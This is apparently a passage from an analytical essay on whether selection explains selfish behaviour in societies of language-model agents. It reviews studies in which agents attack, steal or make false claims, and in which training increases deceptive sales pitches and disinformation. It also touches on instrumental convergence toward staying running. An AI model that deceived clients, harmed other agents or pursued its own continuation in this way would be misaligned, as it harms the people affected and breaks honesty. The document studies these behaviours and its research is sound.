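Masumori and Ikegami's society fails this check, even though its agents behave differently from one another. In a run with plentiful food, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, while a sizeable minority saved up far more first. Masumori and Ikegami point out that this diversity arose from identical starting conditions. For selection to act on it, the offspring of savers would have to save more than other newborns, and nothing they are known to inherit would make them do so.

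It also matters which experiment a claim refers to. In the run just described, the researchers had switched off attacking and sharing. They switched both back on in a longer, 1,000-step experiment, where no agent could reproduce while the population was at its cap of 60. Agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes attacked in that experiment, so it included both births and selfish behavior. The 83.3% attack rate for GPT-4o comes from separate two-agent trials without food, where neither agent had enough resources to reproduce.

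In those trials, the attack rate depended heavily on wording. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Without that sentence, both Gemini models attacked in half of the trials. Adding it stopped Gemini-2.5-Flash from attacking but did not change Gemini-2.5-Pro's attack rate. None of the other five models attacked under either wording, and Claude-3.5-Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials without the added sentence.

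The reported percentages are consistent with six trials per model and wording. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials without the added sentence and in one of the six with it. The reported standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude-Sonnet-4 shared energy 0.333 times per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches two shares in one trial and none in the other five. With so few trials, the fall in GPT-4o's attack rate is at most weak evidence that the sentence had an effect. If it had none, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

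Masumori and Ikegami's own explanation is pre-training, which happens outside the simulation. They argue that human writing about decisions and resources reflects survival habits that evolution shaped. Six trials per condition are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is consistent with a society whose agents have no heritable differences.

Three other worlds do have heritable differences. In Survival Arena, the world that Ivan Pasichnyk built for *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, each agent has six attributes, including strength, speed and charisma, which are listed in its prompt. A newborn receives the average of its two parents' values plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise keeps the averaging from erasing the differences over time. If agents pair at random, averaging halves the variance of each attribute every generation and the noise adds 1, so the variance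 would settle at about 2, ignoring the limits of the scale.

Each agent in Moroni and colleagues' study carries a number between −1 and 1, called alpha, that marks kinship. A newborn gets its parent's alpha with a small random change. In *TerraLingua*, the prompt describes each agent's personality by its position on several scales from psychology, including honesty-humility and dominance, that run from −1 to 1. A newborn copies its parent's values, and each value has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. *Jevolution* (2026), a world of animal-like agents, also mutates the traits of offspring, but the experiment does not include training the agents' decision-making.

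### Does the difference change selfish conduct?

Simulations without language models often make behavior heritable by design. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026) describes a model of early settlements at Aksum in which offspring inherit their parent's strategy with a 5% chance of mutation. The strategy is a rule that the program carries out, so offspring that inherit it behave accordingly. A language model reads an inherited line of text along with everything else in its prompt, and the line may not affect its behavior.

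Moroni and colleagues used the system prompt to tell agents that the more two agents differed in their marker, alpha, the more inclined they were to attack each other. But over 135 runs with GPT-4o-mini, the difference had almost no effect on attacks. Agents that attacked differed in alpha from adjacent agents by 0.645 on average, while agents that did something else differed by 0.606. The correlation was 0.024, so the difference in alpha explained less than 0.1% of the variance in attacks.

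Aggression could still have been heritable despite this result, because the gap is a property of a pair of agents, not something an agent inherits. An agent inherits its own alpha, which may have mattered more. Moroni and colleagues found the highest attack rates where the attacker or the target had an alpha near −1 or 1, and they call alpha's absolute value the main genetic correlate of aggression. Averaged over all groups of targets, their published attack rates are about 1.7% of opportunities for attackers with an alpha near −1 or 1 and 0.9% for attackers with an alpha near zero.

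If alpha caused that difference, selection would have had something to act on. The program gave the founders their alphas at random, which supports a causal reading. But two agents that stayed side by side created a new opportunity at every step, so a few long standoffs could account for much of the pattern. Later agents also inherited their location along with their alpha, so location could explain some of the difference.

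Moroni and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that agents with extreme alphas moved less and so spent more time next to others. That could increase their number of attacks, but it does not obviously explain a higher rate per opportunity. The second is that GPT-4o-mini treats negative numbers as more threatening. Agents did attack targets near −1 more often than targets near 1 (2.01% of opportunities against 1.35%), but this shows which agents get attacked and is little evidence about which agents attack. The study therefore has an inherited marker but has not established an inherited difference in aggression. A cleaner test would present the model with the same situation many times and change only the agent's own alpha.

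In Survival Arena, strength determines how much damage an attack does, so strong agents might well attack more often. The experiments cannot show whether they do when agents can reproduce, because only one of Pasichnyk's 22 completed runs allowed reproduction, and it had no attacks. Another run, which required the same amount of food per turn but did not allow reproduction, had 76. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* concludes that competition for mates eliminated aggression, but this rests on a single run with reproduction, which also differed from the other run in grid size, length and available actions. Whatever the reason for the lack of attacks, selection could not act on differences in attacking in that run because no agent attacked.

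*TerraLingua* is more promising because its agents can steal energy from one another. Its designers included the traits honesty-humility and dominance partly to offset the cooperative habits that models acquire in training. Even so, conflict, deception and killing were rare, and agents helped one another more often than they acted purely for themselves. Comparison with the study's condition without personality traits can show whether the traits affect a society as a whole. Selection, however, depends on how agents low in honesty-humility fare relative to more honest agents in the same society. The researchers have published their full dataset, so others could make this second comparison.

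### Does the conduct change how many copies an agent leaves?

Selfish agents may gain energy without leaving more offspring. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, where the population is capped, an agent that kills a neighbour takes its energy and makes room for a birth. Both could help the attacker reproduce, but any agent with 150 units of energy can use that room, including one that attacked no one. The paper does not compare the number of offspring left by attackers and by other agents, so it is unknown whether attackers leave more or fewer.

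Attacking can also harm the attacker. In Moroni and colleagues' world, the agent with more sugar usually wins a fight, and the loser dies. Attackers won 58.5% of the time, so roughly four in ten attacks killed the attacker. To make up for those deaths, attackers that won would need to leave about 1.7 times as many further offspring as they would have left without fighting (1 divided by 0.585). An inherited tendency to attack could easily become rarer under these rules.

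Reproduction in Survival Arena also depends on another agent's consent. Half of the founders, called providers, can propose, and the other half, called choosers, accept or refuse after seeing the provider's attributes and resources. Hoarding food might make a provider more attractive, so selfish providers could have more offspring without any violence. In the one run with this rule, 17 attempts produced three offspring, far too few to tell whether hoarding helped.

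Selection on aggression depends on whether agents that steal or attack more often than others in the same run have more or fewer offspring. Comparing whole societies does not show this. In *TerraLingua*, agents were more aggressive when food was abundant than in the main condition, where it was scarce, and their populations died out sooner, after an average of 419 steps compared with 1,671. This does not establish that aggression reduces reproduction, because the agents with abundant food also received a longer history in their prompts, and populations with the longer history but scarce food died out early too. Aggressive agents can also leave more offspring than their neighbours in a society that is heading for extinction.

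### Does the run last for enough generations?

The number of time steps is a poor measure of how many generations have passed. Masumori and Ikegami's rules do not include death from old age, so when the population is at its cap, well-fed agents could live through most of a 1,000-step run while hardly any new ones are born. One can count generations by labeling each founder 0 and each newborn one higher than its parent.

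The number needed depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose that offspring copy their parents exactly and that selfish agents leave r offspring for every one that a restrained agent leaves. The ratio of selfish to restrained agents is then multiplied by r each generation:

ratio after t generations = starting ratio × r^t

Selfish agents take about 23 generations to go from half of the population to 90% when r = 1.1, and between five and six when r = 1.5.

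Chance matters more in a small population. If 60 newborns each draw a parent at random from a population that is half selfish, the selfish share will typically differ from one half by about 6.5 percentage points in a single generation. An advantage of r = 1.1 shifts the expected share by only 2.4 points. Selection can still outweigh chance over many generations because it acts in the same direction each time, but one generation of one run would provide little evidence of it.

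Survival Arena's three newborns are far too few. Even if all three had been more aggressive than the founders, that could easily have been luck. In Moroni and colleagues' study, a run lasted at most 200 steps and reproduction made up less than 5% of decisions. Populations that began with 50 agents shrank to about 10 at best, so chance would have had more influence as each run went on. The paper does not give the number of generations.

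Populations in *TerraLingua* last for many more generations. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, and populations in the main condition lasted 1,671 steps on average. Any agent alive at the end of a run of that length is at least 16 generations removed from the founders. For comparison, the Vallinder and Hughes experiment reviewed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* ran for 10 generations.

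Mutation counteracts selection over 16 generations. A trait in *TerraLingua* changes about eight times in that period, and without limits on the scale, the accumulated changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. The scale runs only from −1 to 1, so without selection, mutation would mostly erase a family's original honesty-humility score. A shift in the population's average would need steady selection, or a consistent bias in copying, to continue.

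*TerraLingua* comes closest to passing the check among these newer worlds. However, its main results concern artifacts and social groups, and a claim that selfish traits spread would need a separate analysis. A few other societies, including the market simulation, were designed with selection in mind. The table compares the four designs and *TerraLingua*.

| Society | What a newborn receives from its parent | Where the case for selection fails |
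|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Nothing, as there are no births | No agents are born or copied (question 1) |
| Sugarscape world of Masumori and Ikegami | The weights and system prompt that all agents share; no reported inheritance of notes | Agents have no known heritable differences (question 3) |
| Survival Arena | The average of both parents' attributes, with mutation | No attacks in the only run with births (question 4), and only three newborns (question 6) |
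| Kin-marker world of Moroni and colleagues | A mutated marker, half of the parent's sugar and a neighbouring cell | No established effect of an agent's own marker on its aggression (question 4) |
| *TerraLingua* | Mutated personality traits and a gift of energy | No clear failure; the case needs a count of thefts and offspring by trait (questions 4 and 5) |

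## How to trace selfish behaviour to the model, the prompt or the memory

When selection cannot explain why agents keep acting selfishly, the cause must be in the model's weights or in the text the model reads. A researcher can change that text one part at a time: the standing instructions, the agent's memory, and the description of its current situation, including what other agents are doing.

The four remaining possible causes are a disposition (a tendency the model acquired in training), the wording of the instructions, the memory and the situation. Six experiments help to tell them apart.

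| Experiment | If the selfish behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | The two models differ in disposition | Wording, memory, situation, or a disposition both models share |
| Reword the prompt but keep the rules | Wording | Disposition, memory or situation |
| Erase the memory | Memory | Disposition, wording or current situation |
| Exchange two agents' memories | Memory, if each agent starts to act like the other | The agent's own instructions or its situation |
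| Replace its partners with scripted ones | Situation | Disposition or wording, if it exploits even generous partners |
| Pose the same decision at step 1 and step 100 | Memory built up during the run | Disposition or wording, present from the start |

Replies are random, so each comparison needs many repetitions, in separate runs where possible. Agents in the same run influence one another, so a hundred choices from one run are much weaker evidence than one choice from each of a hundred runs.

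### Swapping the model

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having copies of each play games with one another for up to 500 rounds. In one game, the Public Goods Game, all players gain if everyone contributes, but each does better by holding back. When agents could see the last 80 rounds, those running on Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time and those running on GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 4%. The rules and the prompt were the same, so the difference came from the weights.

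That does not make GPT-OSS-120B selfish in general, because with the same amount of memory it cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting, but if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. A model's disposition is its tendency to respond to certain texts in a certain way, so a claim about it needs evidence from more than one game.

Swapping the model in the middle of a run can mislead because the old model's notes stay in memory. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied agents that shop and plan trips over several sessions. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions budgets and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When it took over a history written by the smaller model, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. The tasks were not social dilemmas, but if selfish habits carry over in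 the same way, swapping models without clearing the memory will understate the difference between them.

There are two ways to compare the effects of two models on behaviour. Starting each model with no history measures its whole effect, including the effect of the history it then creates. If both models instead receive the same recorded history, the comparison measures only how differently they respond to it.

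The prompt should also not reveal which model an agent runs on. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed agents from up to five model families and varied only what the agents knew about each other. When agents could see each other's model family, the groups split by family and used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. If swapping an agent's model also changes a visible label, a change in behaviour could therefore come from the model or the label.

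### Rewording the prompt

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found no credible effect on how close players came to an efficient outcome. This result only covers rewording that keeps the same meaning. The sentence that Masumori and Ikegami added, which told agents they were players in a game, changed what the situation appeared to be. A good test includes both rewording that keeps the meaning and rewording that changes the apparent situation.

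The size of the payoffs in a prompt can also affect how a model behaves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this should not change the behaviour of a player who cares only about the payoffs. Over 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models, cooperation shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across models described none of them well.

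The same experiment gave each agent the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger payoff scales, the Claude and Gemini models cooperated less if told this. Someone who tested the persona line at only one scale could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its effect.

Memory has to be off when testing the effect of a prompt's wording, because an answer given under one wording may otherwise influence the answer under the next. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) uses a new session for every trial, with one request, one reply and an empty system prompt.

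### Erasing the memory

Liu and colleagues let agents see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or above, excluding runs with no memory, where cooperation was usually low.

The effect of erasing memory depends on how much the researcher erases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents running on GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 21% of the time when they could see 80 rounds, 36% with five, 99% with one and 47% with none. Cutting the history from 80 rounds to one would therefore make memory look far more harmful than erasing all of it. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 3% of the time with no memory and 100% with any amount, so erasing all of that model's memory would itself cause selfish behaviour.

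Long histories could reduce cooperation through their length or their content. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a Trust Game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and it recovered less when they left more real rounds in place. Content therefore matters even when length is fixed. The experiment does not establish whether the agents had been retaliating for recorded betrayals or continuing whatever pattern they saw.

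The effect of memory also depends on the instructions. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when the prompt told it to reason first. This game had the largest gap for that model, so it is an extreme case.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a similar dependence in a larger society. They placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a two-dimensional plane. Each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours for 500 steps and remembered up to three past encounters with each opponent. The prompt gave every agent a random personality profile in one version of the experiment and no profile in the other.

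| Encounters remembered per opponent | Cooperation with personality profiles | Cooperation without profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The first column of results averages ten runs per row and the second only three, but the gap between the columns is large. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with disagreeable or anxious profiles defect first, and that memory then spreads the distrust. Agents always had some defections to remember, because the program started about half of them as defectors and later flipped about 3% of choices at random.

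Removing all memory helped cooperation in Hishiki and colleagues' study but often hurt it in Liu and colleagues' games. One possible reason is that Hishiki and colleagues' agents could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so without memory they had more information than Liu and colleagues' agents.

Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of the agents' sentences about the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with memory of three encounters. The same comparison over just the first 30 steps showed a fall from +0.49 to −0.09, which they take as a sign that the model itself interprets memories negatively. But the populations may already have differed by then, and an accurate sentence about a betrayal would probably score as negative. Giving the model identical histories would be a better test.

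### Two models, with and without memory

Changing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer when two causes act together. Suppose a researcher runs two models, A and B, with memory on and off, and records one choice from each of 100 separate runs in every condition. These numbers are invented:

| | Memory off | Memory on | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: selfish choices | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
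| Model B: selfish choices | 12% | 60% | +48 points |
| Effect of using B instead of A | +2 points | +45 points | |

Model B with memory makes four times as many selfish choices as model A with memory. A researcher who only swapped models with memory off, or only erased model A's memory, would miss this effect and conclude that the factor they changed hardly matters.

The interaction is the difference between the two memory effects, 48 − 5 = 43 points. Going from model A without memory to model B with memory raises selfish choices by 50 points. Changing only the model adds 2 points, adding only memory adds 5, and the remaining 43 appear only with both changes. Those 43 points therefore can't be divided between the model and the memory. The average effect of memory, 26.5 points, is too high for model A and too low for model B.

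Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple difference. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the 43-point estimate is about 7.5 points. With six runs per condition, it would be about 31 points, and the researcher could not rule out an interaction of zero.

In Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's defection rate rose from 8% to 79% when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, while Gemma-3-12B's stayed at zero.

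Ranking the causes by size is also risky, because the ranking depends on which versions of each cause the researcher tested. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes thirteen agents on a social network for AI agents. Their personality files affected behaviour most, especially the length of their replies, while the choice of model and the operating rules had smaller effects. More similar personality files, or more different models, could have reversed that order.

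### Exchanging two agents' memories

Besides erasing a memory, a researcher can exchange two agents' memories to test whether each agent's notes produce its particular behaviour. Suppose one agent raids its neighbours and another shares. If the researcher exchanges only their notes and the agents swap behaviours, the notes caused the change. If both behave as before, the difference between them more likely comes from their instructions, energy or neighbours.

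A useful measure of the change, which Choi and colleagues apply to model swaps, is

shift = (behaviour after the exchange − recipient's usual behaviour) / (donor's usual behaviour − recipient's usual behaviour)

A shift of 0 means the recipient behaves as it always did, and 1 means it behaves like the donor. If the raider normally attacks in 60% of encounters and the sharer in 10%, a sharer that attacks in 40% after receiving the raider's notes has a shift of 0.6.

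*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports such exchanges in a society of agents that talk on three simulated social platforms. The agents all ran on the same model but had different personas in their prompts. One had a strongly authoritarian persona, and the researchers gave twenty ordinary agents either its persona or its memory. On a battery of personality tests, either one moved an ordinary agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent, and the memory had a slightly larger effect. The two figures add up to about 120%, so they cannot be separate shares of a whole.

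In a running world, Alisch and colleagues swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents but left their personas unchanged. One of the two, the authoritarian agent, had already stopped acting. The agent that received its history took no actions over the next 24 hours, while an unchanged copy took 49. The authoritarian agent took only 4 after receiving the other's history. Its writing came to resemble the other agent's, but its activity mostly did not recover. All of these results come from one authoritarian donor in one world with one model, and none measures selfishness.

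Exchanging notes between agents shows that behaviour depends on the notes, but not why the notes contain what they do. An agent prompted with a suspicious persona may record more slights than one with a trusting persona. The prompt would then affect the agent's behaviour through its memory.

### Scripted partners

An agent surrounded by attackers may attack only because they do. A scripted partner, whose moves come from fixed code, removes this uncertainty because it reacts predictably.

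Three scripted partners are enough for a first test: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects only once. An agent that exploits the first cannot be retaliating, so its selfishness probably comes from the model's disposition or the prompt's wording. If it is selfish only towards the second, the situation explains most of its behaviour. The third partner tests whether the agent forgives. Hishiki and colleagues report that a study by Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting after an opponent defected once. In a society of such agents, one accidental defection could end cooperation permanently, and the log would then show widespread selfishness that no agent had deliberately started.

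Partners can also differ in memory. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw the last 2 rounds with agents that saw the last 80. When both agents ran on Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Trust Game, the one with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. The model and the game were the same for both, which suggests that memory caused the gap. However, the two agents also faced different opponents. Pairing each with the same scripted partner would remove that difference.

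### The same decision at step 1 and step 100

An agent's behaviour often changes during a run because its circumstances change, for example when food runs out or neighbours become hostile. To find out whether the agent itself has changed, a researcher can save a copy of it at step 1 and another at step 100, then give both the same decision with the same description of the surroundings. Alisch and colleagues test saved copies outside the running world so that the questions do not affect the run.

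If an earlier and a later copy of an agent have the same weights and instructions and face the same described situation, only memory can cause a systematic difference in their behaviour. Erasing the later copy's memory should then restore the earlier behaviour. If it does not, something else in the text given to the model has changed without the researcher noticing.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. Ten agents shared a small Llama 2 model and began with no personality or memory. They differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, they sent messages to nearby agents, summarised their situation as their new memory, and moved.

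Before and after the run, the researchers gave each agent a 93-question test that sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine agents began with one type and the tenth with another. By the end, the ten agents had five types among them, with four agents sharing the most common type and three sharing the next. No agent had died, reproduced or passed on an inherited difference.

The type labels may exaggerate the change, because several of the initial scores were close to the boundary between types. Conversation seems to have increased the variety of types, but part of the change happened without it. In ten runs at each messaging range, more types appeared when agents could exchange messages than in the control without messages. The most common final type was the same with or without messages, and it differed from the type nearly all agents started with. Takata and colleagues did not test selfishness,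 but their agents show how individual differences can develop from a single model and a common starting prompt.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents can also change their instructions as they go. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder knew its true abilities, but the client saw only the bidders' claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. GPT-4o played the client and also counted false statements, for which it had access to the truth. Winning a contract with false claims is selfish in the sense used here because it harms the client and any more honest rival.

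Deception was common even before any rewriting. When the instructions did not mention it, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of turns that contained deception rose more clearly, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

The goal that guided the rewriting also mattered. When the researchers told agents to favour honesty, only about 40% of turns were deceptive. But Gemini and Kimi then made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral rewriting. Whether the honesty goal worked for these models therefore depends on the measure.

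Ying and colleagues call this process evolution and describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that a rare alternative cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment does not test this claim, because each agent revised its own instructions once and no agent copied another's. In the terms of the Price equation, each agent had exactly one successor, itself, so fitness did not vary and the selection term was zero. Averaged over the six models, the share of deceptive turns rose from 48% to 63% when the instructions did not mention deception. The whole rise came from changes within individual agents, which the equation counts as transmission.

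The experiments described earlier can show what causes such a change. Restoring the original instructions would show how much the new text contributes. Falsely telling some agents that they had won would show whether losing leads them to write more deceptive instructions.

### When agents copy one another's notes

If each agent reads only its own notes, memory explains how individuals change. If agents copy notes from others, memory can carry inherited differences, and selection becomes possible when they copy successful agents more often, even if no agent is born or dies. For example, one agent in a group of ten might write that raiding its neighbours is profitable, and grow rich. If three others copy the note because its author is rich, and start raiding too, the number of raiders rises from one to four through selection.

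The copied note has to reproduce the behaviour, not just mention it. A note that agent 3 raids its neighbours might make readers guard their food without making them raid. The exchange experiment can measure this, because a shift close to 1 means an agent that receives the note will act much like its author. The form of the note also matters, since Choi and colleagues found that full histories passed on the earlier model's habits more strongly than summaries did.

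To show that selfishness was inherited, a study would have to find that agents copying selfish peers became more selfish than agents copying generous ones. Better performance after reading other agents' notes is not enough. *SAGE* (2026) gave agents access to their peers' histories and found that some that had stopped improving on their own made large gains, while the strongest agent did not surpass its solo performance. In competitive settings, the agents improved in general but did not develop strategies against particular opponents.

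In Takata and colleagues' simulation, one agent added the hashtags "#cooperation" and "#competition" to its messages at the first step. A neighbour and an agent that joined the group later both adopted them. The agents had no food or score, so material success could not determine whose hashtags spread. If they had gathered food and copied the notes of whoever had the most, instructions to take from others could have spread by selection, even though all ten agents shared the same weights.

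## Whether selection outside the simulation explains the selfishness

If a researcher swaps models, rewords prompts and erases memories, and traces an agent's attacks to its model's weights, someone who favours a Darwinian explanation can reply that selection may have acted before the simulation began. It could have done so when developers built the model from human writing, when they trained it with rewards, or when users chose it over other models. This reply is compatible with the thesis, which covers only what happens inside a simulation, but if it is right, selection still explains the selfishness.

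### Immediate and historical causes

Biologists give two kinds of answer when asked why an animal does something. Ernst Mayr, who made the distinction well known in 1961, asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began its migration on 25 August. The immediate, or proximate, causes were the shortening days and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The historical, or ultimate, cause was that selection had favoured birds that left, because warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.

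The immediate causes of an agent's attack are the model's weights and the text the model has just read. The historical causes are whatever gave the weights their values. These historical causes can affect the agent only through the weights, so two models with identical weights will behave alike even if one came from years of competition and the other from a random number generator. A historical explanation is therefore compatible with the finding that the weights, or the memory, caused an attack.

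The claim that selection outside the simulation made a model selfish needs its own evidence, because a model can have a history that involves no selection. To show that selection was responsible, one has to find a past population that varied in selfishness, in which the more selfish variants left more copies that resembled them.

### Human evolution in the training text

Masumori and Ikegami's explanation that models pick up evolved survival habits from human writing partly fits this pattern. The population that varied and reproduced was human, and no earlier model left more copies because it attacked its neighbours. Selection similarly explains the depth of a finch's beak in a photograph, even though it did not act on photographs.

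The philosopher Maarten Boudry also traces such behaviour to human writing. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that models produce threats and deception because they are good at continuing stories. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, and in a romance it will declare its love. This could explain why adding one sentence about a game seemed to change how often GPT-4o attacked.

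But human writing also records generosity, and evolution shaped that too. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude-3.5-Haiku usually shared. Both had learned from large amounts of human text, so that alone cannot explain why they differ. The difference could come from which texts each developer used or from later training. To test the role of the text, one could train two otherwise identical models, one without stories of conflict over food, and run both in the same world.

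Selfish behaviour could also arise without selection or imitation. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay running, because it cannot reach the goal otherwise. Boudry considers this argument, known as instrumental convergence, speculative and points out that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program can only output moves, while many agents can run code and use the internet. But Masumori and Ikegami's prompt gave the agents no goal, so the argument applies to their simulation only if the model supplied one itself.

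### How reward-based training resembles selection

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further with rewards. The model writes replies, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This process resembles selection, and for very simple learning rules the two match exactly.

In one learning rule, a learner chooses action i with probability x_i and receives a reward u_i between 0 and 1. After each choice, it adds αu_i(1 − x_i) to the probability of the chosen action, where α is a small step size, and multiplies all the other probabilities by 1 − αu_i, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

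With probability x_i, the learner chooses action i, and x_i rises by αu_i(1 − x_i). With probability x_j, it chooses some other action j, and x_i falls by αu_j x_i. The expected change is therefore

E(Δx_i) = αx_i[u_i(1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j u_j] = αx_i(u_i − ū)

where ū is the learner's average reward. Biologists call the right-hand side replicator dynamics. In their version, x_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, u_i is that type's fitness, and offspring always have their parent's type. The expression x_i(u_i − ū) is also the selection term of the Price equation for a trait scored 1 for type i and 0 for the rest. On average, then, one learner's habits change just as the makeup of a breeding population would.

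Language models learn by more complicated rules. A common approach, the policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Suppose a model has two possible actions, a single weight that sets the odds between them, and a probability p of choosing the better one. Replicator dynamics make p grow in proportion to p(1 − p), while the policy gradient makes it grow in proportion to the square of p(1 − p). Both favour the better action, but the policy gradient raises p much more slowly when that action is rare.

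### An experiment with simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a training method that comes closer to replicator dynamics. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then said which they preferred. One version of the training, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the majority's choice and discarded the other message. The other version, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both.

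Suppose that a share p of the model's messages are deceptive and that a deceptive message beats an honest one with probability ½ + s. Both messages are deceptive with probability p², and one of each kind appears with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of winning messages that are deceptive is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(½ + s) = p + 2s·p(1 − p)

If the trained model imitates the winners perfectly, p′ is its new rate of deception. The rate again follows replicator dynamics, with a fitness difference of 2s. Suppose 1% of messages are deceptive at first, and deceptive messages win 60% of contests with honest ones. One round of training raises the rate to 1.2%, and it passes 50% in round 25.

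El and Zou trained on 1,024 items per task, in a single pass, and tested on 1,024 others. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

| Harm | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
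| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
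| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more often after training but contained less disinformation.

Some of the study's best-known figures are paired with results from a different model or training method. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is how far Llama's win rate exceeded 50% after rejection fine-tuning, while the marketing figure is the relative rise in its misrepresentation after text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%). The social media figures both come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 points while its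 disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

That last change is too large to be chance, but several others could be. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57%, which is five or six more pitches in 1,024. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 50.1%, so if the rise was real, it brought almost no extra sales.

El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans as well as to simulated customers. To show that selection for persuasion increased the deception, we would also want to know whether deceptive messages won more often than honest ones from the same model. The main results compare each model before and after training, so they don't show whether deception helped pitches win or accompanied some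 other change, such as more vivid writing.

### Where the resemblance ends

In El and Zou's experiment, messages competed, but only one model was trained. The messages did not die if they lost or gain anything they could use to reproduce if they won. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. The experiment could just as easily have rewarded the most honest message, or a request to be switched off. Training makes a model selfish only if selfish replies, or something linked to them, earn higher scores.

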